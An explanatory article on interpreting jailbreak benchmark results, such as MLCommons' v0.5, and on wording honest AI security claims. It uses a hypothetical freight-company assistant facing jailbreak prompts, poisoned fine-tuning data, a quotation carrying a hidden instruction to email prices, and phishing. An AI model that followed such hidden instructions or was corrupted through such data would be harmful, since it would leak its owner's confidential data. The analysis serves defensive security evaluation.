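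All 39 models had open weights, so an attacker could have retrained any of them, but MLCommons tested each model only as released. A model with a small gap would still offer poor protection against someone willing to retrain it.

MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, omits the models' names, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a model. MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026, but in June it still described version 0.5 as a draft on its website.

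Goel and colleagues do not present the score as a measure of risk. An attacker needs to succeed only once, they point out, so one could argue that all success rates above zero carry almost the same risk. They also found that the choice of techniques strongly affected the average. All but one of the text techniques cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points. The benchmark weights every technique equally, so the weak ones make the average damage look smaller. In a separate test with images, one technique worked every time on one model and never on another, and averaging the two results would hide that difference.

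### The weakest link

The weakest-link argument applies to surfaces as well as techniques. An attacker who can choose will take the easiest route available, so an average over all the routes overstates the protection.

Suppose a rival wants last year's prices from the freight company's assistant and can spend a month trying. The success rates below are invented.

| Route | Surface | Chance of success in a month |
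|---|---|---|
| An agency worker talks the assistant out of its rule against revealing the prices | Input | 2% |
| Someone slips harmful examples into the company's fine-tuning data | Model | 1% |
| A quotation contains a hidden instruction to email the prices | System | 7% |
| A thief tricks a clerk into giving up a password | Human-social | 30% |

The four rates average 10%, which would be the rival's chance of success only if the rival picked a route at random. A rival who knows the company's weak point will go after the clerk's password and succeed 30% of the time. The highest of several rates can never be below their average, so the average never overstates the success rate of an attacker who chooses the best route.

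A rival with enough time could try all four routes. If the results are independent,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.93 × 0.70) ≈ 37%

Suppose the company tests only the chat window and finds the 2%. The figure is correct, but a headline such as "98% secure" would be badly misleading. The test shows that a rival as skilled as the testers, with access to the chat window, has at least a 2% chance of succeeding against the whole system, but it doesn't show how much higher that chance could be.

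The argument also affects where the company should spend its money. If it eliminates the chat-window attack, the average falls from 10% to 9.5%, but the rival's best chance stays at 30%. If it halves the success rate of phishing, the rival's best chance falls to 15%.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* extends the idea to competing companies and describes frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model. That seems right when someone is seeking dangerous information that several models could provide. The claim doesn't apply to the freight company's prices, because breaking into another company's assistant won't reveal them.

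### Where the argument goes too far

The weakest link depends on which routes an attacker can reach and is willing to use. The agency worker may try a few prompts out of curiosity but have no intention of phishing a colleague. For that person, the relevant chance is 2%, and a test of the chat window is the right test. A haulier who will hide a line in a quotation but won't steal a password has a 7% chance.

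What an attacker can reach may change during an attack, though. A thief who gets the clerk's password can also use the chat window and open every file the clerk's account has access to. A company that leaves a surface out of a test because outsiders can't reach it is relying on its login page and its staff to keep them out, so it needs some evidence about those as well.

The easiest attack may not be the most harmful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stolen clerk's account costs the company $5,000 on average, while a corrupted model that leaks data from every conversation costs $500,000. Multiplying each cost by its chance of success gives

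stolen account: 30% × $5,000 = $1,500
corrupted model: 1% × $500,000 = $5,000

If people try both attacks equally often, the one less likely to succeed is the bigger risk because it does more harm. Severity ratings could supply weights for the harm from some attacks, but the current scales for cyber jailbreaks would rate the theft of a price list at zero, so the company has to estimate that loss itself.

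A narrow defence can also prevent a lot of harm, even if it doesn't protect the most vulnerable point. Suppose 100 attackers target companies with similar assistants. Eighty of them can only type into a chat window, and they succeed 20% of the time. The other 20 use phishing and succeed 30% of the time. On average, 22 attacks succeed. If a new classifier cuts the chat-window rate to 2%, the average falls to 7.6. Phishing still works 30% of the time, but about two-thirds fewer attacks succeed overall.

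This result assumes that attackers who meet the classifier either give up or keep trying prompts. If half of the 80 switch to phishing and succeed as often as the others, the total rises again to about 19, and most of the benefit disappears. How much a narrow defence helps therefore depends on how many attackers can change their method. That number is hard to find because a company that blocks an attacker rarely learns what the attacker tried next.

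When one surface is blocked, probably few casual misusers move to another, since they tend to try a prompt from a forum and lose interest. Many more well-funded groups probably do, because they have the money to try several routes. A company worried mainly about casual misuse can reasonably start with the chat window, but if it expects well-funded attackers, it should look for its weakest surface first.

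### How to word an honest claim

The claim "Our assistant resists 98% of attacks" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. It needs to name the surface tested, because of the weakest-link argument, and the attacker and the harm, because of the objections to that argument. It also needs to give the number of attempts allowed, since a defence that holds for ten may fail after a thousand, and the date of the test, because models and attacks change. It should end with what the testers left out.

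The freight company could write:

Fifty testers with ordinary staff accounts each had a month to test the assistant. In November 2026, one of them got it to reveal last year's prices through the chat window. The company did not test attacks that used stolen passwords, instructions hidden in quotations or changes to the fine-tuning data.

This claim is less impressive than "98%", but a manager can act on it. It also includes the number of testers, so the manager can see that the 2% comes from a single success. If the company installs a new version of the model in December, the manager can tell from the date that the result may no longer apply.

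The October 2025 text results from MLCommons can be put in the same form:

| Part of the claim | MLCommons text benchmark |
|---|---|
| Surface | Input: single messages, using templates and encodings |
| Attacker | A user who can only send prompts and relies on known techniques |
| Budget | One attack prompt for each technique and request |
| Harm | An answer that breaks the benchmark's rules in any of 12 categories, with no weighting for severity |
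| Date | October 2025, with models chosen from a list of late August |
| Not tested | Conversations, machine-optimised text, altered weights, hostile documents and tools, deception of people |

On this reading, the 20-point gap is good evidence that well-known prompts weaken the safeguards of open models, but it is not evidence about an agent that reads email. The benchmark also allows few attempts, fewer than an attacker would have who can rephrase a failed prompt and send it again.

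Testers can state their scope before they have any results. Maple and colleagues say they list their exclusions to show what the results will and won't measure. One exclusion is attacks in other languages, so a reader worried about those knows to look for another test.

A claim that covers several techniques should give a result for each. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends that organisations publish success rates by family of attack for every model release. It also suggests a manual review of any model whose results differ by more than 15 percentage points between test regimes. Cisco sells AI security products and so benefits from more testing, but the advice is sound, because an average of 10% can come from four rates near 10% or from three near zero and one near 40%, and the two cases need different fixes.

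Severity ratings need a date, since a score of zero for capability gain in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028, as Tom's Hardware points out. A claim that a jailbreak is harmless should also name the tools the assessor used for comparison.

Listing what a test left out can become a formality. A company could attach the same two pages of exclusions to every report, and nobody would read them. It would be more useful to put the most worrying omission first. In the freight example, that is the stolen password, because a thief who has one needs no skill with language models, and the company has no figure for how often its clerks would give theirs away.
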